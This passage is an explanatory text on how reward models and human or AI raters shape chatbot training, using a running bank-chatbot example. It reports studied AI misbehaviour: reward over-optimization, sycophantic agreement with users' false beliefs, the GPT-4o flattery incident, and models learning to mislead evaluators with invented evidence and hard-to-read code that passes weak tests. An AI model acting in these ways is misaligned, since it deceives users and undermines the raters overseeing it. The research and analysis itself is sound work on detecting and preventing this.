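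A predicted rating can mislead because the reward model gets the raters' opinion wrong, or because it correctly predicts a mistaken opinion. Suppose the bank rewards its chatbot for clarity. The few one-line replies in the reward model's training data all happened to be good, so the reward model gives any one-line reply a high score, and the chatbot starts to answer everything in one line. The reward model is wrong here, since raters would dislike many of these replies if they were asked to rate them. In other cases the raters are wrong, as when they give high clarity scores to loan replies that leave out the later interest rate. The reward model predicts those scores correctly, and the chatbot learns to leave the rate out.

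To find out which has happened, the bank can have people rate the trained chatbot's replies and ask customers what the loan costs. The results might look like this:

| | Predicted clarity | Raters' clarity score | Customers who know the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 5.0 | 60% |
| After training, reward model wrong | 6.5 | 4.0 | 60% |
| After training, raters wrong | 6.5 | 6.5 | 30% |

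New ratings can correct the reward model's error by adding data on how people react to one-line replies. But if the same people do the rating, they will overlook the missing rate again, so their new ratings will contain the same error.

Raters' errors do the most damage when raters miss more in one style of writing than in another. Suppose the chatbot can answer in two styles, and the bank knows how many false claims 100 replies in each style contain:

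| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 10 | 15 |
| False claims that raters catch | 8 | 5 |
| False claims that raters miss | 2 | 10 |

If raters mark a reply down for each false claim they notice, style B gets the better ratings, and training favours it, because they notice 5 false claims in B and 8 in A. But B actually contains 15 false claims and A only 10, so customers receive ten unnoticed false claims instead of two. If raters had caught half of the false claims in each style, they would have counted 5 in A and 7 or 8 in B, and training would have favoured A. Raters can therefore miss many errors and still rank the styles correctly, as long as they miss about the same share in both.

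### Over-optimization

*Over-optimization* occurs when further training raises the predicted score but lowers the true score. Developers had often seen this, but measuring it carefully would have taken too many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model compared pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its choices. They then optimized a chatbot against one of the smaller models and checked its replies with the gold model.

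They used two of the methods described earlier, picking the best of *n* replies and reinforcement learning. To express how far each had moved the chatbot from its original behaviour, they used a distance *d*, the square root of a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ (the KL divergence). The gold score, starting from 0, followed these formulas:

- Best of *n*: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
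- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β how fast the gain wears off. For best of *n*, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score changes as follows:

| Replies to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

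The small reward model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula for best of *n* from tests with up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error in the reward model doesn't by itself explain the decline in true scores. Suppose each predicted score is the true score plus an independent random error, and the true scores and errors follow bell curves with the same spread. A reply predicted to score 2 points above average then has an expected true score 1 point above average, which is half the predicted improvement but still an improvement. The true score can fall only if the errors follow some other pattern, such as being largest on unusual replies.

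More comparisons and larger reward models led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot had the same effect as stopping the training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that avoid a reward model, such as DPO.

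Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's judgment as the truth, so their curves show the effect of errors in the reward model but not of errors by raters. If human raters share a weakness, the replies can get worse even while people's ratings of them keep rising.

### Confident and long answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a real case resembling styles A and B. They had five language models answer requests in different tones, and crowd workers marked the errors. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

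| Tone | Factual errors, according to crowd workers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and their percentages correspond to only about 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the true error rates may differ less than the last column suggests. But chance probably doesn't explain the wide gap between the two columns for assertive answers. Cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

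Other crowd workers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. Quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. In a separate set of answers, factual errors lowered the quality score much less than refusals did. Raters also preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. A reward model can learn the same preference, as the English HelpSteer3 model did.

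The researchers suspect that training on ratings makes models more assertive. Llama 2, the only model in the comparison trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer a reply because it agrees with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from a public preference dataset on 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. However, no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

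The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions. For each, crowd workers who could not look anything up chose between a reply that explained the mistake and a persuasive reply that agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. For the hardest, the reward model used to train Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, scored the agreeing reply higher 45 per cent of the time.

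Sharma and colleagues then used this reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a chatbot they had told to agree with the user. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of its picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful reply. Actual training had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was present at the start, so ratings can't be its only cause.

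*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the same data and two other collections, including Community Alignment. The replies raters preferred were slightly more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training on preferences therefore seems to encourage flattery only for some topics and some ways of collecting ratings.

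*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that training can still turn a limited bias into a large one. Ideal reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(β × the gap in their scores), where β increases as the penalty for departing from the original chatbot weakens. Suppose the original chatbot agrees with a customer's false belief 20 per cent of the time. Replies that correct the customer score 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, but the other one in ten is charming enough to score 3.

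| β | Chance that the chatbot agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 58% |

The agreeing replies score only 0.3 on average, and light training makes them rarer. Strong training favours the few charming ones so heavily that the chatbot agrees more than half the time. A bank that tested its chatbot after light training could conclude that the ratings discourage flattery. If the original chatbot almost never agreed with false beliefs, training would have little to amplify. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

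Newer models still give way to users, but how often depends on the test. When Sharma and colleagues answered with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers. The difference between these figures doesn't measure progress, because the first prompt also expresses disagreement and a model can admit a mistake without changing its answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a finding that models from seven families agreed with false beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average when a user stated an opinion.

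### Do models learn to mislead raters?

A chatbot rewarded for convincing people could become better at convincing them of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

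For the stories, 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the story, which was about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) long. For the programs, ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct decisions. The researchers compared the evaluators' verdicts on the same 250 questions per task before and after training. They trained the story model with two different reward models, based on judgments of similar arguments and on general preferences between chatbots' answers, respectively. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program.

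| Training | Evaluators' mistakes, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the models were correct barely more often. The trained story models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program.

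Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The program had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened versions no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories. The chatbot therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so persuasive writing was the main way to get a higher score.

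Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general preferences with a newer model that could read whole stories. They also gave the stories to the reward model and had the chatbot reason before answering. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the stories and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They re-ran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the evaluation with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. Their paper had not mentioned this.

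The evaluators did make the mistakes shown in the table, but the experiment is weak evidence that well-designed training produces models that mislead people. Chandna and colleagues still consider the danger plausible. They note that deployed products optimized for user feedback have misled people, and OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users. But feedback from users differs from ratings by paid raters.

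### Remedies

| Remedy | Helps with errors of the reward model? | Helps with errors of the raters? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert raters | No | Yes |
| More time | No | Yes |
| Access to sources | Yes, if the reward model gets them too | Yes |
| Separate questions for separate properties | No | Partly |
| Fresh ratings of the trained model's replies | Yes | No, if the same people give them |
| Checks against facts | Yes | Yes, where someone can establish the facts |

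The evidence that experts or more time would help is indirect. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 20.3 per cent of ordinary answers, almost five times as many as their crowd workers found. The crowd workers could search the web, but their pay implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, so the comparison doesn't show whether knowledge or time made the difference. A little more time may not be enough. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators made more mistakes when judging the trained model's programs than the original model's, even though they spent slightly longer on each one (558 seconds against 540).

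The evidence for providing access to sources is stronger, at least for the reward model. In Chandna and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot learned to answer correctly only when both it and the reward model had the full story. Similarly, a reward model without the loan's terms can't check whether a new reply states the right interest rate, even if it was trained on millions of accurate ratings.

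Asking about each property separately directs raters' attention, but doesn't make their answers independent. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers paired with the wrong request. Raters correctly marked them as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, although the facts were the same. Still, people who had checked for particular errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. The developer also has to reward every property that matters, as the rise in omissions in the PrivacyAlign experiment showed.

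Fresh ratings let the reward model learn from the kinds of reply that training has made common. After each round of training, the bank could ask people to rate a few hundred new replies, then compare their scores with the reward model's predictions and retrain it. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, which supports this, but they kept each reward model fixed during training and did not test new ratings. The method is also limited by raters' mistakes. If Wen and colleagues had used their evaluators' verdicts on the trained story models as new training data, they would have rewarded about two thirds of the wrong answers.

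Checks against facts can correct both kinds of error. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts just enough reward from agreeing replies to keep the model from agreeing with false beliefs more than it originally did. This also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false. Searching the model's internal activity for signs of deception did not replace such checks. One search method almost perfectly detected programs that a model had been trained to sabotage, but it did little better than chance on the programs from Wen and colleagues' training.

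The bank could write a program that compares each loan reply with the loan's terms and withholds the reward if the reply mentions the interest-free period but not the 30 per cent rate. The chatbot might then learn to state the rate in a footnote that customers skip, just as Wen and colleagues' model learned to pass two simple tests without solving the problem. The bank would still have to test whether some customers understand the replies, and keep their answers out of the training so that the chatbot can't learn to satisfy that test too.

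## Can scraped signals or AI models replace human raters?

Most ways to fix a badly trained chatbot require more human ratings, and the bank has to pay for each one. It could instead use the thumbs-up marks its app already records from customers, or have an AI judge score all 2,000 replies overnight. As with a readability formula, the bank first has to check how closely these substitutes match the ratings it would otherwise pay for.

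### What a click records

Paid raters judge every text they are given, but most customers who read a reply never react to it. Suppose 10,000 customers read a bank's reply, and 8,000 are satisfied and 2,000 are not. If 1 per cent of the satisfied customers tap thumbs up and 6 per cent of the dissatisfied ones tap thumbs down, the bank gets 80 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down. Only 40 per cent of the recorded reactions are positive, although 80 per cent of the customers were satisfied.

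People also click for reasons that have little to do with the text.

| Signal | Who leaves it | What else it may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote on a forum | Members who saw the comment and chose to vote | Agreement, a good joke, an early place in the thread |
| Stars in a review | Customers who chose to write one | The price or the product |
| Thumbs-up for a chatbot's reply | Users who chose to react | Relief at good news, pleasure at being agreed with |

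The timing of the click also matters. A customer may give the loan reply a thumbs-up immediately because six months without interest is good news, then discover the 30 per cent rate in the seventh month, when the app no longer prompts for a rating.

Even a huge number of votes can come mostly from a few people. *Cura* (2023) used votes from Reddit users who had agreed to make their votes public. The most active 10 per cent cast 86 per cent of the votes, and 74 per cent of all votes were upvotes. People who publish their votes may not be typical, but a bank should expect a similar imbalance among customers who react to its chatbot.

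### Votes on Reddit

Developers have trained reward models on forum votes for years because votes are plentiful. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, labelling the comment with more upvotes in each pair as better. *WorldPM* (2025) similarly used upvotes minus downvotes from Reddit, StackExchange and Quora.

A comment's votes depend partly on when it appeared, since more people see early comments. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford tried to correct for this in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. They included a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. Suppose one comment appeared at 9 a.m. and has 50 points, and another appeared at noon and has 80. SHP records the noon comment as preferred because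 it scored higher despite being posted later. If the noon comment had only 30 points, SHP would leave the pair out, because the morning comment might be better or might just have had more readers. Researchers still use the dataset, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) restates the rule.

The rule removes the advantage of posting early, but it also makes the later comment the preferred one in every pair. A reward model could learn to favour whatever distinguishes late comments, such as correcting what others have written. The votes are also not independent, because Reddit displays the scores, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that a high score attracts further upvotes. People might have voted differently if they had not seen the scores.

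The researchers also required every comment to have a score of at least 2. This filters out junk, but it leaves few examples of replies that readers rejected, which a bank would particularly want its chatbot to avoid.

Forum voters were not asked to judge a specific property, such as clarity. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose forums where they expected people to reward helpful answers, and they caution that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of Reddit's AI search, cites earlier findings that upvotes depend on how a comment is written and what a community rewards. *ComPO* (2024) adds that members of two forums may prefer different answers to the same question. Consistent with this, a model trained on SHP's cooking questions did poorly on questions about cars, although a model trained on all 18 SHP forums predicted the preferred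 comment 72 to 73 per cent of the time.

Votes are not the only signals that can be scraped. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, distinguish "found" judgments, which people leave behind without being asked for a rating, from "elicited" ones, which raters give on request. They collected 317 million found judgments of 2.8 million texts, including accepted research papers, book deals, prizes and upvotes for jokes. Some of these take more thought than a rating, since an editor who accepts a book has to publish it. But about two thirds of the judgments are reactions to news organisations' posts on Twitter. The researchers also had to look for factors unrelated to the writing, such as the time of day when someone posted a text.

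### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

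OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and it also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

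This can happen without anyone changing the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 5 points and a flattering one 3, while the thumbs-based signal gives the honest reply 4 and the flattering one 7.

| Weight of the thumbs-based signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Training favours the honest reply until the thumbs-based signal gets more than 40 per cent of the weight, and then it favours flattery.

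OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI followed the users' positive reactions and later called this "the wrong call". The trial with users had measured thumbs-up reactions, preferences between replies and how much people used the chatbot. This was partly the same kind of reaction that the update had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to pass.

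After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a release, even when users' reactions look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. OpenAI had said a few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

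OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. The company still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. By the same reasoning, a bank could have people review the replies that customers mark down, without rewarding its chatbot for every thumbs-up.

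### How often AI judges agree with people

The bank can ask an AI judge about clarity or disclosure directly, which it can't do with a click. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared such judgments with people's by repeating classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Each task was a yes/no question about 100 texts, such as whether a passage contains negative campaigning. Thirteen language models and three people applied the same written rules. The people were the three doctoral students who ran the study, and they neither trained for the tasks nor discussed difficult cases.

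The table shows average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) for the seven tasks on which the human raters agreed most and the seven on which they agreed least. It leaves out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse.

| | Tasks with higher human agreement | Tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between people and each of 12 models | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

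On the harder tasks, the models agreed with the people more than the people agreed with one another. This can happen if the people make more random mistakes. Suppose two people each give the wrong answer on a random 20 per cent of texts. Both are right on 64 per cent and both are wrong on 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent. A judge who never makes mistakes would agree with each of them on 80 per cent.

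People and models also struggled with the same texts. On the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the third person about 89 per cent of the time when the other two people gave the same answer, and 66 per cent when those two differed. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided the two people. When the researchers rewrote the vague rules for one task, agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer rules.

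The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who classified 20 texts each and agreed with the three doctoral students less than the models did. A bank that replaces hurried crowd workers with an AI judge may therefore lose little, at least on questions that a written rule can settle. But the researchers prepared the rules with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, which might have made the rules easier for models to follow. They checked the wording against the original articles and got similar results with three studies that had published detailed rules.

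### What agreement leaves open

When an AI judge and a person disagree, either may be wrong, or both answers may be defensible. According to the replication, disagreement alone is no reason to prefer the human answer. By the same reasoning, their agreement doesn't show that either is right. If an AI judge gave the loan reply a 2 for deceptiveness, it would agree closely with A, B, D and E, miss the same omission they did, and disagree only with C, who had noticed it.

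The researchers regard the matching patterns as indirect evidence that people and models are picking up the same content. That inference is reasonable for tasks such as finding mentions of taxes, where both can point to the words. It is weaker for deceptiveness, because a model that has learned from human writing may share people's assumption that a precise and friendly text is honest. An AI judge of clarity is supposed to predict customers' own answers, so it is wrong when it disagrees with most of them.

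### Predicting people's preferences

AI judges often do worse at predicting which chatbot answer a person will prefer. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with about 62 per cent of the votes on 10,000 pairs of answers. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge agreed with 68.1 per cent of the votes on 155,577 Arena pairs. The second study left out ties and longer conversations, so the two figures do not show which judge was better.

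Inconsistent voting probably explains part of the shortfall. People who repeated their comparisons after three days made the same choice 68 per cent of the time, as would the two people in the earlier calculation who slip on a fifth of texts. If Arena users are equally inconsistent, even a judge that always picked the answer a user usually prefers would match only 80 per cent of the votes. By this rough calculation, 62 per cent agreement would mean that the judge picked the user's usual preference in about 70 per cent of cases, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The judge also has only the text, without the user's knowledge of what the question was for.

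*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a higher figure, 85 to 90 per cent agreement with people, as a rule of thumb. But agreement depends heavily on which pairs of answers are compared, since almost any judge can tell a good answer from a nonsensical one. The bank therefore has to measure agreement on its own replies instead of relying on a figure from elsewhere.

### Where AI judges go wrong

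Many of an AI judge's mistakes follow a pattern, so they don't cancel out over thousands of texts as random mistakes largely would. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features, such as length, correlated with reward models' preferences at 0.36 and with people's at −0.12, meaning that the models rewarded these features on average while people slightly disliked them.

An AI judge can also be good at judging one property and poor at judging another. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026), three fairly small models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3) compared pairs of corrected sentences. The table shows how often the models' choices matched people's.

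| Question | Best of the three judges | Majority of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Which correction is better overall? | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| Which is more grammatical? | 77.0% | 74.5% |
| Which is more fluent? | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Which better preserves the original meaning? | 68.5% | 49.0% |

The judges' majority vote did no better than chance at recognising which correction preserved the meaning, because two of the judges did badly and outvoted the third. A developer who looked only at the overall result would not have noticed this. The researchers could identify the best judge only because they had human ratings for comparison. The judges did better in a separate check of pairs where all three had preferred the same correction and most human raters agreed about the meaning. They matched the human verdict on meaning in 21 of 25 of these pairs, but such pairs are probably easier.

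AI judges do not show every bias that researchers expect. Ryu and colleagues suspected that they would favour corrections that rewrote the whole sentence, as language models often do. In the cases checked, people chose the rewritten version 83 per cent of the time and AI judges chose it 67 per cent of the time.

An AI judge is also limited by its instructions, which can contain only what somebody has managed to put into words. Spangher and colleagues compared two kinds of model for predicting found judgments. Some were trained directly on the texts and the judgments. Others saw only how programs and AI judges had scored the texts on long lists of written criteria. The models trained on the texts predicted better in all seven fields, with especially large gaps for fiction and reviews of research papers. The researchers don't claim this shows that people have knowledge they can't express, since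 the criteria may have been incomplete in other ways. But if a bank turns "clear" into a checklist, the checklist will probably miss some of what its customers respond to.

### Training on AI-made labels

Developers also use AI judges to label training data. Ryu and colleagues trained a reward model to score corrected sentences, using 2,400 pairs on which all three AI judges had preferred the same correction. The model matched people's choices between sentences about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent when GPT-4.1-mini judged the sentences directly. This suggests that AI labels can produce a useful reward model. It doesn't show that they are as good as human labels, because the researchers didn't also train a model on human labels for the same pairs.

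Discarding pairs on which the AI judges disagree seems to help. Four people checked 50 pairs with unanimous AI verdicts and 50 with split ones. At least three of the four agreed on 31 of the unanimous pairs and 19 of the split pairs. The AI verdict matched theirs on 24 of those 31 pairs and 11 of those 19. These numbers are small, and about a quarter of the unanimous verdicts that could be checked still went against what people preferred. Filtering also removes the difficult cases from which a reward model might learn most.

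As with human raters' mistakes, random errors in these labels mostly weaken the training, while errors that favour one kind of reply can reverse the ranking of replies. If an AI judge favours longer replies, adding more of its labels would only train the reward model more thoroughly to reward length.

Some developers therefore use the AI model to explain existing labels, not to replace them. For *RightDiff* (2026), a large model listed the differences between two replies, wrote criteria for judging them, applied the criteria and chose a winner. The researchers discarded the explanation if the model's choice contradicted the existing label, or if the explanation quoted words that were not in the replies. This keeps the model from overruling the label, but it also removes pairs where people preferred a reply for a reason the model did not identify. Human labels add the most on those pairs.

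*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a large set of labels from an AI judge with a smaller set from people. It defines bias as the difference between the probability that the AI judge prefers a reply and the probability that a person does. If 60 per cent of people and 80 per cent of the judge's verdicts favour the same reply, the bias is 20 percentage points. This bias can differ from one pair of replies to the next, so a developer has to learn where the judge goes wrong as well as how often.

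### When an AI judge is worth using

Cost is the most obvious argument for using AI judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts a human comparison at $2 to $5 and an AI judge at about a tenth of that, so 100,000 comparisons would cost $200,000 to $500,000 with people and $20,000 to $50,000 with an AI judge. The saving would be smaller if the AI judge replaced crowd workers, because at the pay assumed earlier, the bank's 10,000 ratings cost about 14 pence each.

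An AI judge also doesn't get tired or stricter over the course of a day. If the bank keeps the same model and instructions, it can rescore last year's replies and compare them with this year's. The judge's answers may still change if the supplier updates the model or the bank rewords its instructions. In the replication of political science studies, small changes in wording affected most models' answers more on texts that the human readers had disagreed about. A judge can also give the same wrong answer every time, so consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate.

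The greatest practical advantage of AI judges may be that they can handle long texts. Paid evaluators who had three minutes for a long story made many mistakes, and few crowd workers would read 40 pages of loan terms to check a two-sentence reply. An AI judge can compare the reply with the terms every time. The bank should use one for this check even if customers remain the better judges of clarity.

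The main argument against relying on AI judges is that they tend to make the same errors. Adding more judges, human or AI, helps only if they make their mistakes independently. Gao, Hu and colleagues cite research showing that different language models' errors are often highly correlated, so agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent raters.

AI judges can also make an evaluation circular. If the bank trains its chatbot on one judge's scores and then tests it with the same judge, the scores will probably rise whether or not customers notice an improvement. A different judge that also overrates long answers would show the same false improvement. Human ratings avoid this problem only if people made them, and some paid raters secretly use AI.

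### Correcting AI ratings with a human sample

The bank can combine cheap AI ratings with expensive human ones. Suppose it wants to know what share of 10,000 replies customers find unclear. An AI judge rates all 10,000 and flags 12 per cent as unclear. The bank then draws 500 of the 10,000 at random and shows each to five customers, counting a reply as unclear if at least three say so. This takes 2,500 human ratings, instead of the 50,000 needed if five customers rated every reply.

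| | AI flags | AI doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers find it unclear | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Customers find it clear | 10 | 405 | 415 |
| Total | 55 | 445 | 500 |

In the sample, the AI judge flags 11 per cent and customers flag 17 per cent, so the AI figure is 6 percentage points too low. The bank adds this difference to the AI figure for all 10,000 replies:

12% + (17% − 11%) = 18%

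If the bank had reported the AI judge's 12 per cent, it would have missed a third of the unclear replies. The customers' 17 per cent alone would probably have been slightly too low, because the AI judge flagged slightly fewer replies in the sample than in the whole collection. This suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly clearer replies than average, which the correction takes into account.

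It also makes the estimate more precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15.3 to 20.7 per cent, compared with 13.7 to 20.3 per cent for the customers' ratings alone. To match this precision without the AI judge, the bank would need to check about 730 replies instead of 500.

With a poor AI judge, this simple correction can be less precise than human ratings alone. Suppose the judge still flags 55 of the 500 replies, but customers find only 20 of those unclear. The corrected estimate is again 18 per cent, but its margin of error is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the customers' ratings alone.

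The bank can avoid most of this loss by correcting flagged and unflagged replies separately. In the original table, customers found 45 of the 55 flagged replies unclear and 40 of the 445 unflagged ones. Applying these shares to the full collection of 1,200 flagged and 8,800 unflagged replies gives about 982 and 791 unclear replies, or 17.7 per cent in total. If the AI judge's flags were unrelated to whether customers found a reply unclear, the two shares would be about equal and the result would be close to the customers' own figure.

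### How to choose the texts that people check

The correction works only if every reply has a known chance of being checked. If people checked only the flagged replies, they would find the false alarms but not the 40 unclear replies in the sample that the AI judge missed. The bank would then lower its estimate from 12 to 9.8 per cent, which is further from the truth.

Replies don't all need the same chance of being checked. Suppose that 1,000 of the replies are about loans, and the bank checks 200 of these and 300 of the other 9,000. Customers find 90 of the checked loan replies and 45 of the other checked replies unclear, which is 27 per cent of the 500 checked. But each checked loan reply represents five replies, and each of the others represents 30. The estimate is 90 × 5 + 45 × 30 = 1,800 unclear replies, or 18 per cent of the total.

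Gao, Hu and colleagues developed a method that uses earlier human checks to choose which texts people should check next. It is more likely to pick texts on which the human answer is hard to predict from the AI ratings. The method needed about 870 human votes to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with Arena users, with an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best rival method needed about 1,100. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, the method's intervals stay valid if someone watches the results and stops collecting votes once the estimate is precise enough.

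In a simulation, Gao, Hu and colleagues found that checking the texts on which several AI judges disagree worked markedly worse than choosing texts at random with equal chances. The replication of political science studies nevertheless recommends looking at such texts, because its models tended to disagree where people did. The two recommendations serve different purposes. A bank that wants to find gaps in its rules can read the replies on which AI judges disagree, but when estimating a total, it should not assume that this disagreement shows where people's answers are uncertain.

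### What the correction cannot mend

The correction can work even when the AI judge is inaccurate. Gao, Hu and colleagues simulated judges that were all biased in the same direction, shared most of their errors or failed together on about 8 per cent of texts. The method's intervals still contained the right answer at the intended rate, because they depended on the random checks.

However, the human ratings have to be right, because the method treats them as the truth. If the bank asked about deceptiveness and both the AI judge and the customers failed to notice that some replies omitted interest rates, the corrected figure would not count those replies as deceptive. If people see the AI judge's verdict before giving their own, their answers will move towards it, and the measured difference between the two will be too small.

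The result also applies only to the collection of replies the bank sampled. If the bank retrains its chatbot, the AI judge may start to make different mistakes and the old difference of 6 percentage points may no longer hold, so the bank needs a new sample. The sample is also too small to correct the figures for rare topics. If 2 per cent of the replies concern mortgages, only about ten of the 500 checked replies will.

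Correcting the total doesn't correct the individual ratings. The bank knows that the AI judge missed about 800 unclear replies, but not which ones. It can use the corrected total to compare two chatbots or to decide whether clarity needs attention. It would need correct individual ratings to withhold the unclear replies from customers, or to train a chatbot on the right label for each reply.

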